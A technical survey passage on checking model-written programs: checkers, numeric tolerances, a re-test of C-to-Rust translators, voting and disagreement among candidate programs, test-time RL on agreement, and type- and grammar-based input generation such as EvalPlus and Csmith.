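Fu and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, accept more than one answer. For example, a task might ask for any shortest route between two points, while the reference prints only one. Comparing outputs directly would fail every program that printed a different shortest route. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) leaves such problems out, which avoids this error but narrows the range of problems a model can learn from.

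The alternative is a checker, a program that reads the input and the candidate's output and determines whether the output is valid. For the route, it would confirm that the route exists and is as long as the reference's route. *Solvita* (2026) has a language model write checkers. It instructs the model to compute the answer by brute force when there is only one valid answer, and to verify the problem's constraints when there are several.

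Checkers are hard to get right. Fu and colleagues had a model write them for 700 problems and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 test cases. At the first attempt, 334 were valid. After the model reviewed and corrected its work, 426 were, which still left 39% of the problems without a valid checker. According to *CodeContests+* (2025), model-written checkers reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones.

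*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests each checker on model-written answers before using it. The checker should reject a wrong answer that looks plausible and accept a valid answer that differs from the reference's. To keep out the model's own errors, the test inputs are tiny and a second model reviews each answer. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mainly on the hardest problems, where checking an answer can be almost as difficult as finding it.

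Some tasks have several answers only because the description is incomplete. In SciCode, Hu and colleagues found 77 places where the reference followed a convention missing from the task description. One task splits a matrix into two factors, and two standard ways of finishing the calculation give opposite signs in one column. The factors multiply to the same matrix either way, but the benchmark accepted only one version. Stating the convention in the task fixes this. A check could also multiply the factors and compare the product with the original matrix, as long as it tested the form of each factor too.

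Unordered output needs less work. If a task asks for a set of names in any order, the harness can sort both outputs before comparing them, keeping repeats so that it still detects a missing duplicate. Random output is harder to compare. Chromium, the open-source browser project, replaces the random number function in its JavaScript tests with one that cycles through ten fixed values, and it replaces the clock as well. This works when both programs are expected to draw random numbers in the same order. A correct program that draws them in a different order would fail, and 22 of SciCode's defects involved this kind of dependence on random numbers. For one simulation of a helium atom, Hu and colleagues changed the test to check that the average energy is within 0.05 hartrees of the known value.

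Programs that calculate with decimal fractions round their results, so two correct ones may differ in the last digits. The harness then needs a tolerance, and a careless choice lets wrong results through. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, has a widely used function called `allclose`, which accepts a result $a$ against a reference value $b$ if

$$|a-b| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\times|b|,$$

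where by default atol is $10^{-8}$ and rtol is $10^{-5}$. Suppose a program should return the thickness of a film in metres. The right answer is 2 nanometres, or $2\times10^{-9}$, and the program returns $1\times10^{-9}$, which is half of that. The difference is $10^{-9}$, while the formula allows about $10^{-8}$, so the wrong result passes. A program that always returned 0 would pass as well.

Setting atol to 0 would catch both programs, because the allowance would shrink to $2\times10^{-14}$. But then a correct program would fail whenever the reference value is exactly 0 and rounding leaves a tiny remainder. The author has to choose atol based on the size of the numbers in the task, and $10^{-14}$ would work here. Tolerances that are too tight are also common. SciCode had 13, some of which failed every correct program because of ordinary rounding.

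`allclose` also stretches arrays of different shapes to fit each other, so a program that returns the single number 5 can pass where the right answer is a list of a thousand 5s. Comparing the shapes first prevents this. Ignoring shapes is one case of the wider mistake of comparing only part of the output. A harness that compares only return values will miss a version of `unique` that returns the right list but empties its input list. Comparing everything by default and exempting only what the task allows to vary is safer.

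### Re-testing eleven C-to-Rust translators

In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) examined systems in which a language model writes or repairs the Rust. Of 69 candidates, 34 described a full translation pipeline and reported a success rate from an automated check. Only six of the 34 reported results on inputs that their repair loop (where the model revises the Rust) had never used. Only one, Heimdall, had tested its check on translations known to be wrong. Eleven had released the original C and their Rust in a form that Hassnain could run, and Hassnain re-tested all eleven.

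Fixed scripts generated almost all the inputs, without a language model. For integer arguments, the scripts used the smallest and largest allowed values, powers of two, the integers next to those powers, and some values in between. Command-line programs ran with single options and pairs of options on empty, text, binary and very large files. The harness then compared every output with the C program's.

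A difference counted only if the input met any documented preconditions and the C code showed no detectable undefined behaviour on it. The code had to run with no errors from the memory and undefined-behaviour sanitizers under both GCC and Clang. It also had to give identical results at three levels of compiler optimization, and with characters treated as either signed or unsigned numbers. These checks missed a program that read leftover memory, so Hassnain excluded it by hand.

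Hassnain grouped the differences by their cause in the Rust code and called each cause a defect. Of 180 candidate defects, 160 remained after the exclusions. They were spread over 126 translations, and all eleven systems had some. Of the 160, 93 were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In another 12, the Rust code followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C code. The remaining defect involved shifting the bits of a negative number.

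The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations, including 56 with an outright error.

| System | Translations tested | Defective | Defective but accepted by the system's own check | Planted bugs that the re-test caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | 60–78% |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | 75% |
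| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 | – |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | 0 | 91% |

A zero in the fourth column can mean that the check rejected the translation or that the system released no verdict for it. The systems also translated very different code, from one-line functions to whole compression programs, so the table is not a ranking.

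For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the released check never compared the programs on an input that exposes the defect. In the most extreme case, VERT, one function returns 9 for an input of 3 when it should return 15, an error that almost any comparison would catch. But the released command for VERT's fuzzer just replays saved inputs, and only 2 of the 506 benchmarks include any. VERT's model checker never reached the comparison in any of the defective translations it passed.

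The defect in Syzygy's translated compression program appears when the input is empty. The translation writes nothing, whereas the C program always writes a final block. Syzygy had reported a million successful random tests, but their inputs were all between 10 and 10 million characters long, so none was empty.

SACTOR's test of a translated poker program used adequate input, but the check ignored the result. The program contains a stand-in function that returns "true" for every card. The test prints a failure message but exits with code 0, and the check reads only the exit code. C2SaferRust has a similar flaw in its test of `head`, a tool that prints the beginning of a file. The translated version loses 4,095 bytes of the test's own file, but the test can't detect the loss because it sends the output to a device that rejects all writes and checks only the exit code and error message.

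C2SaferRust's version of `tail`, which prints the end of a file, fails in another way. With the option `-c 3`, it should print the last three bytes, but it prints the last three lines because the Rust code stores the option in a new local variable instead of the shared one that the rest of the program uses. The system's log records this translation as passing, but it failed when Hassnain repeated the documented check, so the log doesn't prove that the released program ever passed.

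FLOURINE's fuzzer correctly rejected all six defective files, but the released collection contained these first attempts by the model instead of the versions that eventually passed.

Hassnain's harness also missed some planted bugs, catching from 20% of them for C2SaferRust to 91% for PtrTrans. For C2SaferRust, 935 uncaught bugs could not be shown to be harmless, and 619 of those were in code that the inputs never ran. The main weakness there was therefore the inputs, and 160 is best read as a minimum. For four of the systems, the harness also allowed an absolute error of $10^{-6}$ in small decimal results, which would let the wrong film thickness from the earlier example pass.

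The exact counts are somewhat uncertain. An AI assistant grouped and labelled the differences, and the author checked a sample of only 12 without seeing the labels. The author and the assistant agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but disagreed twice about whether to count a case. About half of ACTOR's 57 defects concern how the program reads numbers (for example, the Rust may reject `" 12"` because of the leading space), and not everyone would call that a failed translation. The 93 outright errors are the more useful figure, and they are easy to check because each counted defect comes with an input that reproduces it.

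The results support differential testing more than the headline suggests. When Hassnain replayed 1,129 of ACTOR's recorded inputs and compared the outputs in full, the inputs exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected. FLOURINE's fuzzer had also rejected every defective file. Checks caught a defect when they ran an input that exposed it and compared every output. However, this evidence comes mainly from two systems, and it covers only false passes, not how many correct translations the same checks rejected.

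Undefined behaviour could make that second number large. When Hassnain ran VERT's fuzzer properly, for 30 seconds on each function, it reported failures in 24 of the 36 defective integer functions. It found a real difference, on inputs where the C is well-defined, in only 6 of the 24. The other 18 were also defective, so the verdict happened to be right, but the same inputs could just as easily make the fuzzer reject a correct translation.

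Hassnain ends with four recommendations:

- Compare every output on inputs that the repair loop never saw.
- Check that a verifier actually reaches its comparison.
- Release exactly what the check accepted.
- Report how the check itself was tested.

For a training reward, it matters most that the harness can draw new inputs after the model has written its program, and that planting bugs in the reference before training shows roughly what the check will miss.

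### Repair loops and rewards

Almost none of this experience comes from reinforcement learning. The translators compare programs to decide whether to accept them or to tell the model what to repair. Weiss and colleagues send any counterexample back to the model and count a translation as successful if the fuzzer finds none within a time limit. The first round of feedback, which also includes compiler errors, improved the success rate by up to 24%.

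Researchers who train models to translate code mostly base the reward on ordinary tests. Masud and colleagues describe translation rewards that depend on compiling the program and running unit tests. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same. It gives −1 to a translation that passes no tests and otherwise the share of tests it passes, and it also uses a learned score for the model's reasoning. CodeV-R1, a model that writes chip designs, is instead rewarded by comparing each design with a reference.

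If a model writes 16 programs for one task, the harness can limit the extra computing by running the reference once on each input and comparing all 16 outputs with the result. False alarms are a bigger concern. In a repair loop, a false alarm usually causes only one unnecessary revision, and a developer can still look at the final program. In training, the effect isn't limited to one revision, and no developer checks each program. A comparison that works well for repair may therefore need stricter rules about undefined inputs and alternative answers before anyone uses it in training.

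## Comparing candidate programs when there is no reference

Many tasks come with a description but no trusted program. During training, however, a model usually writes several programs for each task, and a harness can compare them by running them all on the same generated inputs and clustering those with identical outputs. The largest cluster's outputs then serve as the reference. The harness can select one program from that cluster as the answer, or reward every program in the cluster to train the model.

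Comparing candidate programs relies on correct programs agreeing while wrong ones fail in different ways. This assumption fails when a task has several right answers, such as finding any shortest route, because correct programs can then land in different clusters. It also fails when a model keeps making the same mistake, because the wrong programs then agree.

### Eight candidates and three inputs

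Suppose a model writes eight programs for `unique` and the generator supplies the inputs `[2,1]`, `[0,5]` and `[]`. Candidate A sorts its output, candidate B drops every 0, and a new candidate C returns `None` for an empty list. The last three columns show three ways the eight programs might divide.

| Program | `[2,1]` | `[0,5]` | `[]` | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
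| Correct | `[2,1]` | `[0,5]` | `[]` | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Candidate A | `[1,2]` | `[0,5]` | `[]` | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Candidate B | `[2,1]` | `[5]` | `[]` | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Candidate C | `[2,1]` | `[0,5]` | `None` | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In Sample 1 the correct programs form the largest cluster, so the vote selects a correct program. In Sample 2 the largest cluster is candidate A, even though on each input most of the programs give the right output. Unrelated bugs have split the programs that preserve order into three small clusters.

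Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, avoid this by giving partial credit. If $o_{i,k}$ is the output of program $c_i$ on input $k$, the program's score is the number of times its outputs match those of the other programs:

$$S(c_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{k} \mathbb{1}(o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}).$$

In Sample 2, a correct program scores 15, candidate A 13, candidate B 11 and candidate C 9, so the rule picks a correct program.

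Partial credit doesn't help in Sample 3, where five of the eight programs sort. Candidate A scores 17 and a correct program scores 15. If the harness gives a reward of 1 to each program in the largest cluster and 0 to the rest, GRPO gives each copy of A an advantage of +0.77 and each correct program −1.29, which trains the model to sort.

The choice of inputs also matters. In each sample, all eight programs would agree on `[1,2]`, `[3,3]` and `[4]`, so the model would learn nothing from these inputs.

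A common way to handle crashes is to discard any program that raises an error on any generated input, but this can remove every correct program if one of the inputs is invalid. *Semantic Voting* (2026) instead treats the error as another output to compare.

### Choosing one program by vote

Launer and colleagues tried partial-credit voting on LiveCodeBench with 64 programs per problem from the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A single program was correct 30.8% of the time, and the program chosen by vote was correct 41.2% of the time. At least one of the 64 was correct on 48.9% of the problems, so voting achieved somewhat more than half of the possible gain. The inputs came from the benchmark's own tests (without the expected outputs), and generated inputs might give worse results.

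Voting depends heavily on how common the right answer is. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) sorted problems by the correct cluster's rank by size. Voting did best when that cluster was the largest, did much worse when it was second, and never found the correct solution when it was third or lower.

DiffCodeGen, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, generates its inputs by fuzzing. Test-time scaling means spending more computing when a model answers a question, instead of training it further. The system works in four steps:

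1. The model writes 18 programs for the task.
2. The system picks one of them and fuzzes it for a minute with a coverage-guided fuzzer, which keeps altered inputs that reach new code.
3. It runs all 18 programs on the inputs the fuzzer kept. The distance between two programs is the share of inputs on which they differ.
4. It divides the programs into two clusters by distance and returns the most central program of the larger one.

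Coverage guidance helps because two programs often differ only in a rarely used branch, which random inputs may never reach. But the fuzzer looks for new branches in only one of the programs, so it isn't guided towards a faulty special case in another. He, Wang and colleagues argue that the choice of program to fuzz should matter little because all 18 come from the same description. This is not very convincing, since the method exists to find differences between the programs.

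On two releases of LiveCodeBench, DiffCodeGen scored 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points higher than a single program. The table compares it with two methods that have a language model write the test inputs. Majority vote picks the program that agrees most with the others on those inputs, and SkyCoder has the model write inputs meant to tell programs apart.

| Correct on LiveCodeBench (%) | Single program | Majority vote | SkyCoder | DiffCodeGen |
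| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4 | 37.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44.8 | 50.8 | 46.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 47.4 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 54.4 |

DiffCodeGen also came first on three smaller Qwen models, so it lost to majority voting on one of the seven models. These are single runs, and the methods differ in their inputs and selection rules, so the comparison can't show how much the fuzzing contributed. The clustering seems to add little. With GPT-4.1 nano, choosing the most central of all 18 programs gave 53.4%, compared with 54.4% when using two clusters.

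### Disagreement as a measure of error

Disagreement is also useful when nobody needs to choose a program. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's incoherence on a task, $I$, as the probability that two programs it writes independently give different outputs on a generated input. The error, $E$, is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output. They prove that

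$$I \leq 2E, \quad \text{so} \quad E \geq I/2.$$

If two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong on that input. Each program is wrong with probability $E$, so the probability that they disagree is at most $2E$.

On the input `[2,1]` in Sample 3, five of the eight programs are wrong, so the error is 62.5%. Two programs drawn independently from the eight differ with probability $2 \times \frac{5}{8} \times \frac{3}{8}$, or 47%. The bound therefore puts the error at 23% or more, far below the actual figure. If all eight programs sorted the input, their outputs would never differ and the bound would be zero, although every program would be wrong.

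Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote 10 programs per task, and a fuzzer produced 1,000 inputs by altering the benchmark's own. Among tasks on which a model made any error, its programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. This detection rate of about two thirds is a share of tasks, not individual programs, and a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. Ranking the models by disagreement alone gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness (correlations of 0.92 and 0.94).

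The study reports no false alarms, and the proof rules them out as long as each input has exactly one right output.

The remaining third goes undetected mostly because the programs make the same mistake. On tasks with no observed disagreement, the average error was still 19% in MBPP and 5% in HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Some of these apparent errors may come from ambiguous descriptions or faulty reference solutions, which a model can't be expected to match.

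Further tests with GPT-4o support this explanation. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised detection on MBPP only from 68% to 74%. Making the model's choices more random raised it from 54% to 81%, and writing 50 programs instead of 10 raised it from 72% to 81%. More varied programs are less likely to all make the same mistake. But an error counts in this study only if the study's own inputs expose it, so these percentages leave out any bug that none of the inputs triggers.

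### Training on agreement

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the tasks it has to solve, without trusted answers. In mathematics, a response usually gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one. Programs have no final answer to compare, so researchers compare the programs' outputs instead.

Launer and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to programs that matched the vote on every input and 0 to the others. Training raised the average share of correct programs from 30.8% to as much as 36.9%. But the share of problems with at least one correct program among 64 fell from 48.9% to between 44.2% and 46.6%. The margins of error are about four points, but the fall appeared in all four versions they tried. Voting after training did no better than voting before it. The model had mostly learned to produce what the vote would have chosen, and Launer and colleagues attribute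 the lack of further progress to agreement on wrong programs.

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* tries to keep the benefit without this cost. Its method, ERPO, has the model write ten inputs for each problem and adds the example inputs from the description. The model then writes 16 programs, and each program's score is the share of inputs on which its output is the most common one:

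$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(z_{ij} \in \mathcal{M}_j),$$

where $K$ is the number of inputs, $z_{ij}$ is the output of program $i$ on input $j$, and $\mathcal{M}_j$ contains the most common output, or several in a tie. A crash scores nothing on that input.

ERPO computes GRPO advantages from these scores, then sets those of the top half of the programs to zero. Most of the remaining programs have below-average scores, so training mainly makes them less likely rather than making the popular ones more likely. A second term limits how random the model's choices can become, because repeated penalties tend to push a model towards increasingly unusual programs.

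The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B after training on LiveCodeBench problems. The last column is the average over three other contest benchmarks, which the model did not train on.

| Training signal | One program correct (%) | At least one of 16 correct (%) | One program correct, other benchmarks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 26.0 | 34.4 | 13.8 |
| Public example tests | 33.8 | 35.4 | 14.3 |
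| Agreement score as the reward | 27.8 | 30.9 | 13.3 |
| Penalty for agreement below 0.5 | 25.7 | 39.4 | 14.9 |
| ERPO | 36.7 | 46.3 | 25.4 |

Rewarding agreement directly produced a small average gain but reduced the number of problems solved within 16 attempts, as Launer and colleagues had also found. ERPO improved both measures, with similar results across three complete runs. It also beat training on the public tests, which have correct expected outputs but miss many bugs. No version in the comparison penalizes programs at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from agreement and how much from penalizing half of each group while controlling randomness.

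### When most of the candidates are wrong

The main objection to all of these methods, as to model-written properties, is that a model can repeat the same misreading. Training on agreement can then make the mistake more common. In the figures behind ERPO, programs that agreed with the majority on every input were still wrong 44% of the time for the 4B model and 52% for the 8B model. Programs with a score of 0.5 or less were wrong more than 91% of the time.

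ERPO therefore uses low agreement as evidence against a program but doesn't use high agreement as evidence for one. This difference is partly because the tasks were hard for the model. Only 26% of the 4B model's programs were correct before training, and full agreement roughly doubled the chance that a program was right, to about half. High agreement would probably be more trustworthy for a model that already solves most of its tasks, which is consistent with the low undetected error on HumanEval.

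Agreement can also mislead when most of the programs are correct. One contest problem asks for $1 + N + N^2 + \dots + N^M$, or the word `inf` if the sum exceeds $10^9$. All 16 programs agreed on all ten generated inputs, yet two were wrong. With $N=2$ and $M=29$ the sum is 1,073,741,823, just above the limit, and those two printed the number instead of `inf`. The inputs included $M=20$ and $M=30$ but not 29. Better inputs would expose this error, but they can't help when every program makes the same mistake.

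Ignoring the top half doesn't protect correct programs in the minority either. In Sample 3, the copies of candidate A score 1, the correct programs 2/3 and candidate B 1/3. ERPO ignores four of the five copies of A, but the fifth keeps an advantage of +0.71 and each correct program gets −0.71. Training therefore still pushes the model in the wrong direction, though less strongly than under ordinary GRPO.

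Yoshiyama and colleagues avoid voting on the target problem. One copy of the model writes a program related to the problem, then writes a new task description based on that program. A second copy practises on the new task and is rewarded based on how its outputs compare with the program's. The program's outputs define the right answers because the program was written first, though the description may not match it. This raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points, without any test for the target problem, on LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least occasionally but less than 70% of the time.

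Self-play did better than voting when the correct cluster was not the largest, but voting did slightly better when it was. Self-play also requires a separate training run for every problem. On problems that the model solved in 10% of attempts or fewer, self-play brought almost no improvement. The majority is most likely to be wrong on those problems, so they still need a check from outside the model, such as a few trusted tests or a reference program.

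## Generating inputs from types and grammars

Testing with properties, reference programs or votes between candidates requires inputs. The simplest input generators use only the declared type of a function's argument, which for `unique` is a list of integers. They can build a new value from the type or alter an existing value while keeping its type.

### Building and altering typed values

A generator builds a list of integers by picking a length and then an integer for each position. It builds a dictionary that maps strings to lists of integers by picking a number of entries, then calling the string generator for each key and the list generator for each value. QuickCheck and Hypothesis combine generators this way, so generators for a few basic types and containers are enough to build almost any nested combination of them.

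Type-aware mutation starts from a seed, an input already known to be valid. EvalPlus, which Liu and colleagues built to grade model-written programs, uses these rules:

| Type | Possible changes |
| --- | --- |
| Integer or decimal number | Add 1 or subtract 1 |
| True/false value | Pick true or false at random |
| String | Remove a piece, repeat a piece, or replace a piece with an altered version |
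| List, tuple or set | Remove or repeat an item, replace an item with an altered version, or insert an altered version of an item |
| Dictionary | Remove an entry, alter the value of an entry, or insert an entry with an altered key and value |

The rule for a container calls the rules for its contents. To turn `{"a": [1,2]}` into `{"a": [1,3]}`, the dictionary rule alters a value, the list rule replaces an item and the integer rule adds 1.

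Three mutations of the fixed test `[1,1,2]` are enough to expose both wrong versions of `unique`, candidate A (which sorts) and candidate B (which drops zeros):

| Change | Input | Right output | Candidate A | Candidate B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | `[1,1,2]` | `[1,2]` | `[1,2]` | `[1,2]` |
| Replace 2 with 3 | `[1,1,3]` | `[1,3]` | `[1,3]` | `[1,3]` |
| Replace the first 1 with 0 | `[0,1,3]` | `[0,1,3]` | `[0,1,3]` | `[1,3]` |
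| Insert 1, an altered 0, at the front | `[1,0,1,3]` | `[1,0,3]` | `[0,1,3]` | `[1,3]` |

Random choices would usually take longer than these lucky ones. The generator adds each valid result to its pool of seeds, so small changes accumulate. But steps of 1 stay close to the original numbers, so exposing a program that fails only above a million requires a seed of about that size. EvalPlus also saves fragments of earlier inputs and reuses them in later ones, which helps when a task needs particular words or values.

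### Preconditions

A type rarely describes valid inputs completely. A binary search, for example, takes a list of integers but only works if the list is in ascending order, a requirement called a precondition. If the generator produces unsorted lists, a correct search can return a wrong answer or disagree with the reference, and the check gives a false fail.

One way to generate a sorted list is to generate random lists and reject any that aren't in ascending order. This works for loose preconditions, such as "the list is not empty", but it rejects most inputs when the precondition is tight. A list of $n$ different integers in random order is ascending with probability $1/n!$, which is 1 in 120 for five integers and 1 in 3.6 million for ten.

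Rejection also changes which inputs are left. Suppose the generator picks a length from 0 to 10, all equally likely, and then that many different integers. The share of lists that it keeps is

$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{n=0}^{10}\frac{1}{n!} \approx 0.25,$$

which looks acceptable. But 92% of the lists it keeps have at most two elements, and only about 1 in 270 has five or more. The harness would report thousands of successful tests while hardly ever searching a list long enough to need a binary search.

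Building valid inputs directly is better than generating random ones and discarding those that are invalid. To produce strictly ascending lists, for example, a generator can take any list, remove the repeats and sort it. This wastes no draws and keeps the longer lists, which filtering would usually reject. Mutating a valid input also helps if the change is small. For instance, `[2,5,9]` is still ascending after 5 becomes 6. Mutation helps less with palindromes, because changing one letter usually breaks the symmetry.

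The precondition also has to be correct. One that is too strict rejects inputs that would expose bugs, as often happened in Jing and colleagues' experiment.

### EvalPlus

EvalPlus combines typed mutation and preconditions with a reference program. For HumanEval it worked as follows:

1. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested the reference solutions to all 164 tasks. They added preconditions by hand to 83 of them, as lines of code such as `assert n > 0`.
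2. ChatGPT read the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and wrote about 30 new inputs per task, meant to be difficult. A model can satisfy requirements such as "the string is a palindrome" that defeat a generator working only from types.
3. A mutation program turned these seeds into about 1,000 more inputs per task within an hour. Mutation is much cheaper than asking a model for every input.
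4. The harness compared each candidate's output with the reference's. It allowed a difference of $10^{-6}$ in decimal results unless the task stated another tolerance, and stopped a test after 200 milliseconds or four times the reference's running time, whichever was longer.

The result, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per task, compared with 9.6 in HumanEval. Liu and colleagues regraded programs from 26 models. Relative to the old scores, the share of tasks that a model solved with a single sampled program fell by up to 19.3%, and the share solved at least once in 100 attempts fell by up to 28.9%. GPT-4, for example, went from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two versions of the open model CodeLlama had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the old tests, but both scored higher on the new ones.

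The comparison also exposed 18 faulty reference solutions in the original benchmark, 11% of the total. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled an edge case such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of them checks whether a date is valid, using this condition to reject impossible days in the shorter months:

```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python groups the first two parts together, so the condition rejects day 31 in every month. HumanEval's own tests missed the mistake, but the generated input `12-31-1999` revealed it.

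Most of the 764 tests turned out to be redundant. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of choosing a smaller set, and the choice made a large difference to GPT-4's score:

| Tests kept | Average tests per task | GPT-4's score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval's own tests | 9.6 | 88.4 |
| Enough to run the same branches of the reference | 11.3 | 86.0 |
| Enough to catch the same planted bugs | 11.4 | 82.9 |
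| Enough to catch the same wrong programs from other models | 13.8 | 78.7 |
| All three criteria together | 16.1 | 78.0 |
| All generated tests | 764 | 76.2 |

Choosing a smaller set of tests that still ran every branch of the code was a poor way to catch wrong programs. Choosing tests that caught other models' mistakes worked much better, probably because different models tend to make similar mistakes. A training run produces plenty of wrong programs that could be used to choose tests this way. The smaller set is again a fixed list, though, so it would be sensible to add some fresh inputs.

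Even the full set runs fairly quickly for small functions. According to the EvalPlus project page, running 200 programs for each of the 164 tasks on all the tests takes about 2 to 10 minutes with 64 parallel processes. Stopping at a program's first failure saves more time. The project also extended MBPP, giving it 35 times as many tests. It later cut the extended benchmark from 399 tasks to 378 because some of the original tests were wrong, and adding generated inputs could not fix them.

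HumanEval+ is still used but is now too easy for the strongest models. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to measure correctness in a study of prompts. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.3-codex, on 24 HumanEval+ tasks, and between 3% and 12% of their first attempts had bugs. Most of the bugs were ordinary logic errors, such as stopping a loop one step early, rather than missed edge cases.

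*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) describes HumanEval+ as probably contaminated, meaning that models have seen its tasks during training. Kadam tested ten techniques meant to improve code quality. Almost all of them lowered the HumanEval+ scores of the two models that started with the highest scores, by as much as 9.94 percentage points. On contest problems published after the models' training, none of the techniques made a clear difference to correctness. Much of the loss was therefore specific to HumanEval+, and a change of a few points there is weak evidence about a strong model.

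The larger test suites still contain errors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) excluded one HumanEval+ task and one MBPP+ task because their reference solutions failed the hidden tests in its harness. Training on these two tasks would have penalized a model for matching the reference. These errors are not evidence against the generation method, which works just as well on new tasks.

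### Inputs that are text or programs

Types are little help when the input is a piece of text with its own structure. Suppose the task is to write a calculator that takes a string such as `(7-2)` and returns the result. The argument's type is just "string", and random strings are almost never valid expressions. A grammar describes the valid ones by giving rules for building them:

- An `expr` is a `digit`, or an opening bracket, an `expr`, an `op`, another `expr` and a closing bracket.
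- An `op` is `+`, `-`, `*` or `/`.
- A `digit` is one of 0 to 9.

The grammar uses 16 different characters. About 1 in 2,600 random five-character strings of these is a valid expression, and about 1 in 2.1 million of nine characters. A generator that follows the grammar produces a valid expression every time. It starts from `expr` and keeps replacing names with one of their alternatives until only characters remain. This sequence of replacements is a derivation:

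```
expr
(expr op expr)
(7 / expr)
(7 / (expr op expr))
(7 / (3 - 3))
```

Some lines make several replacements at once, and the spaces are only for legibility.

The generator also has to control the size of the expression. If it picks the bracketed form with probability $p$ each time, the average number of operators is

$$\frac{p}{1-2p} \quad \text{for } p < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.4$ the average is 2 operators, and with $p = 0.49$ it is 24.5. At $p = 0.6$, a third of the derivations would never end. To allow large expressions without endless ones, generators usually have a depth limit, which forces them to choose a digit once the brackets are nested deeply enough.

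The derivation above ends in `(7/(3-3))`, which follows every rule but has no value because it divides by zero. The grammar describes only how an expression looks, but whether a divisor is zero depends on its value. Allowing only the digits 1 to 9 after a division sign would prevent this, but the generator would then never produce division by a calculated number. Programs raise many more problems of this kind. For example, a variable must be declared before its first use, and an array index must be within bounds.

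### Csmith and YARPGen

C compilers are an extreme case because every test input is a whole program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduces Csmith, which generates random C programs for differential testing. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables, so an error in almost any of them changes the output.

The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler can choose between several results. Csmith avoids them all as it builds the program:

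1. It picks a grammar rule at random, using a table of probabilities for the current position in the program.
2. A filter rejects choices that don't fit there, such as a `continue` statement outside a loop or a block nested too deeply. Csmith then picks again.
3. It chooses variables and types, and applies the same procedure to each smaller part.
4. It analyses the new piece of code, for instance to see where each pointer could lead, and discards the piece if it could be unsafe.

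Some hazards depend on values that are determined only when the program runs. Csmith handles these by adding checks to the program, as McKeeman's system did for arithmetic.

In three years, Csmith found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in eleven compilers. It worked best with large programs of about 81 kilobytes, probably because they combine more features of the language. Adding its programs to the existing test suites of GCC and LLVM (the project behind Clang) barely increased the amount of compiler code that ran, but the programs exposed bugs that those suites had missed.

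Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers print the same wrong result. They suggest this is because the compilers differ enough internally to fail in different ways. A vote among unrelated compilers is therefore much more trustworthy than a vote among 16 programs from one model.

YARPGen, a later generator, handles undefined behaviour differently. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) considers generating programs freely and discarding the undefined ones, but finds that nearly all large programs would be undefined. If each operation had a 1% chance of being undefined, only about 1 in 23,000 programs with 1,000 operations would be usable. The checks that Csmith adds can hide the patterns that a compiler's optimizer looks for, so bugs in the optimizer may be missed.

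YARPGen instead tracks every variable's actual value while it writes the program, which is possible because its programs contain no loops. When an operation would be undefined, it substitutes a similar one that is safe. For example, it replaces a division by zero with a multiplication, turning `(7/(3-3))` into `(7*(3-3))`, and an addition that would overflow with a subtraction. The repair always works at the first attempt. Livinskii and colleagues had also tried deleting and regenerating the faulty part, but this usually took several attempts and sometimes got stuck.

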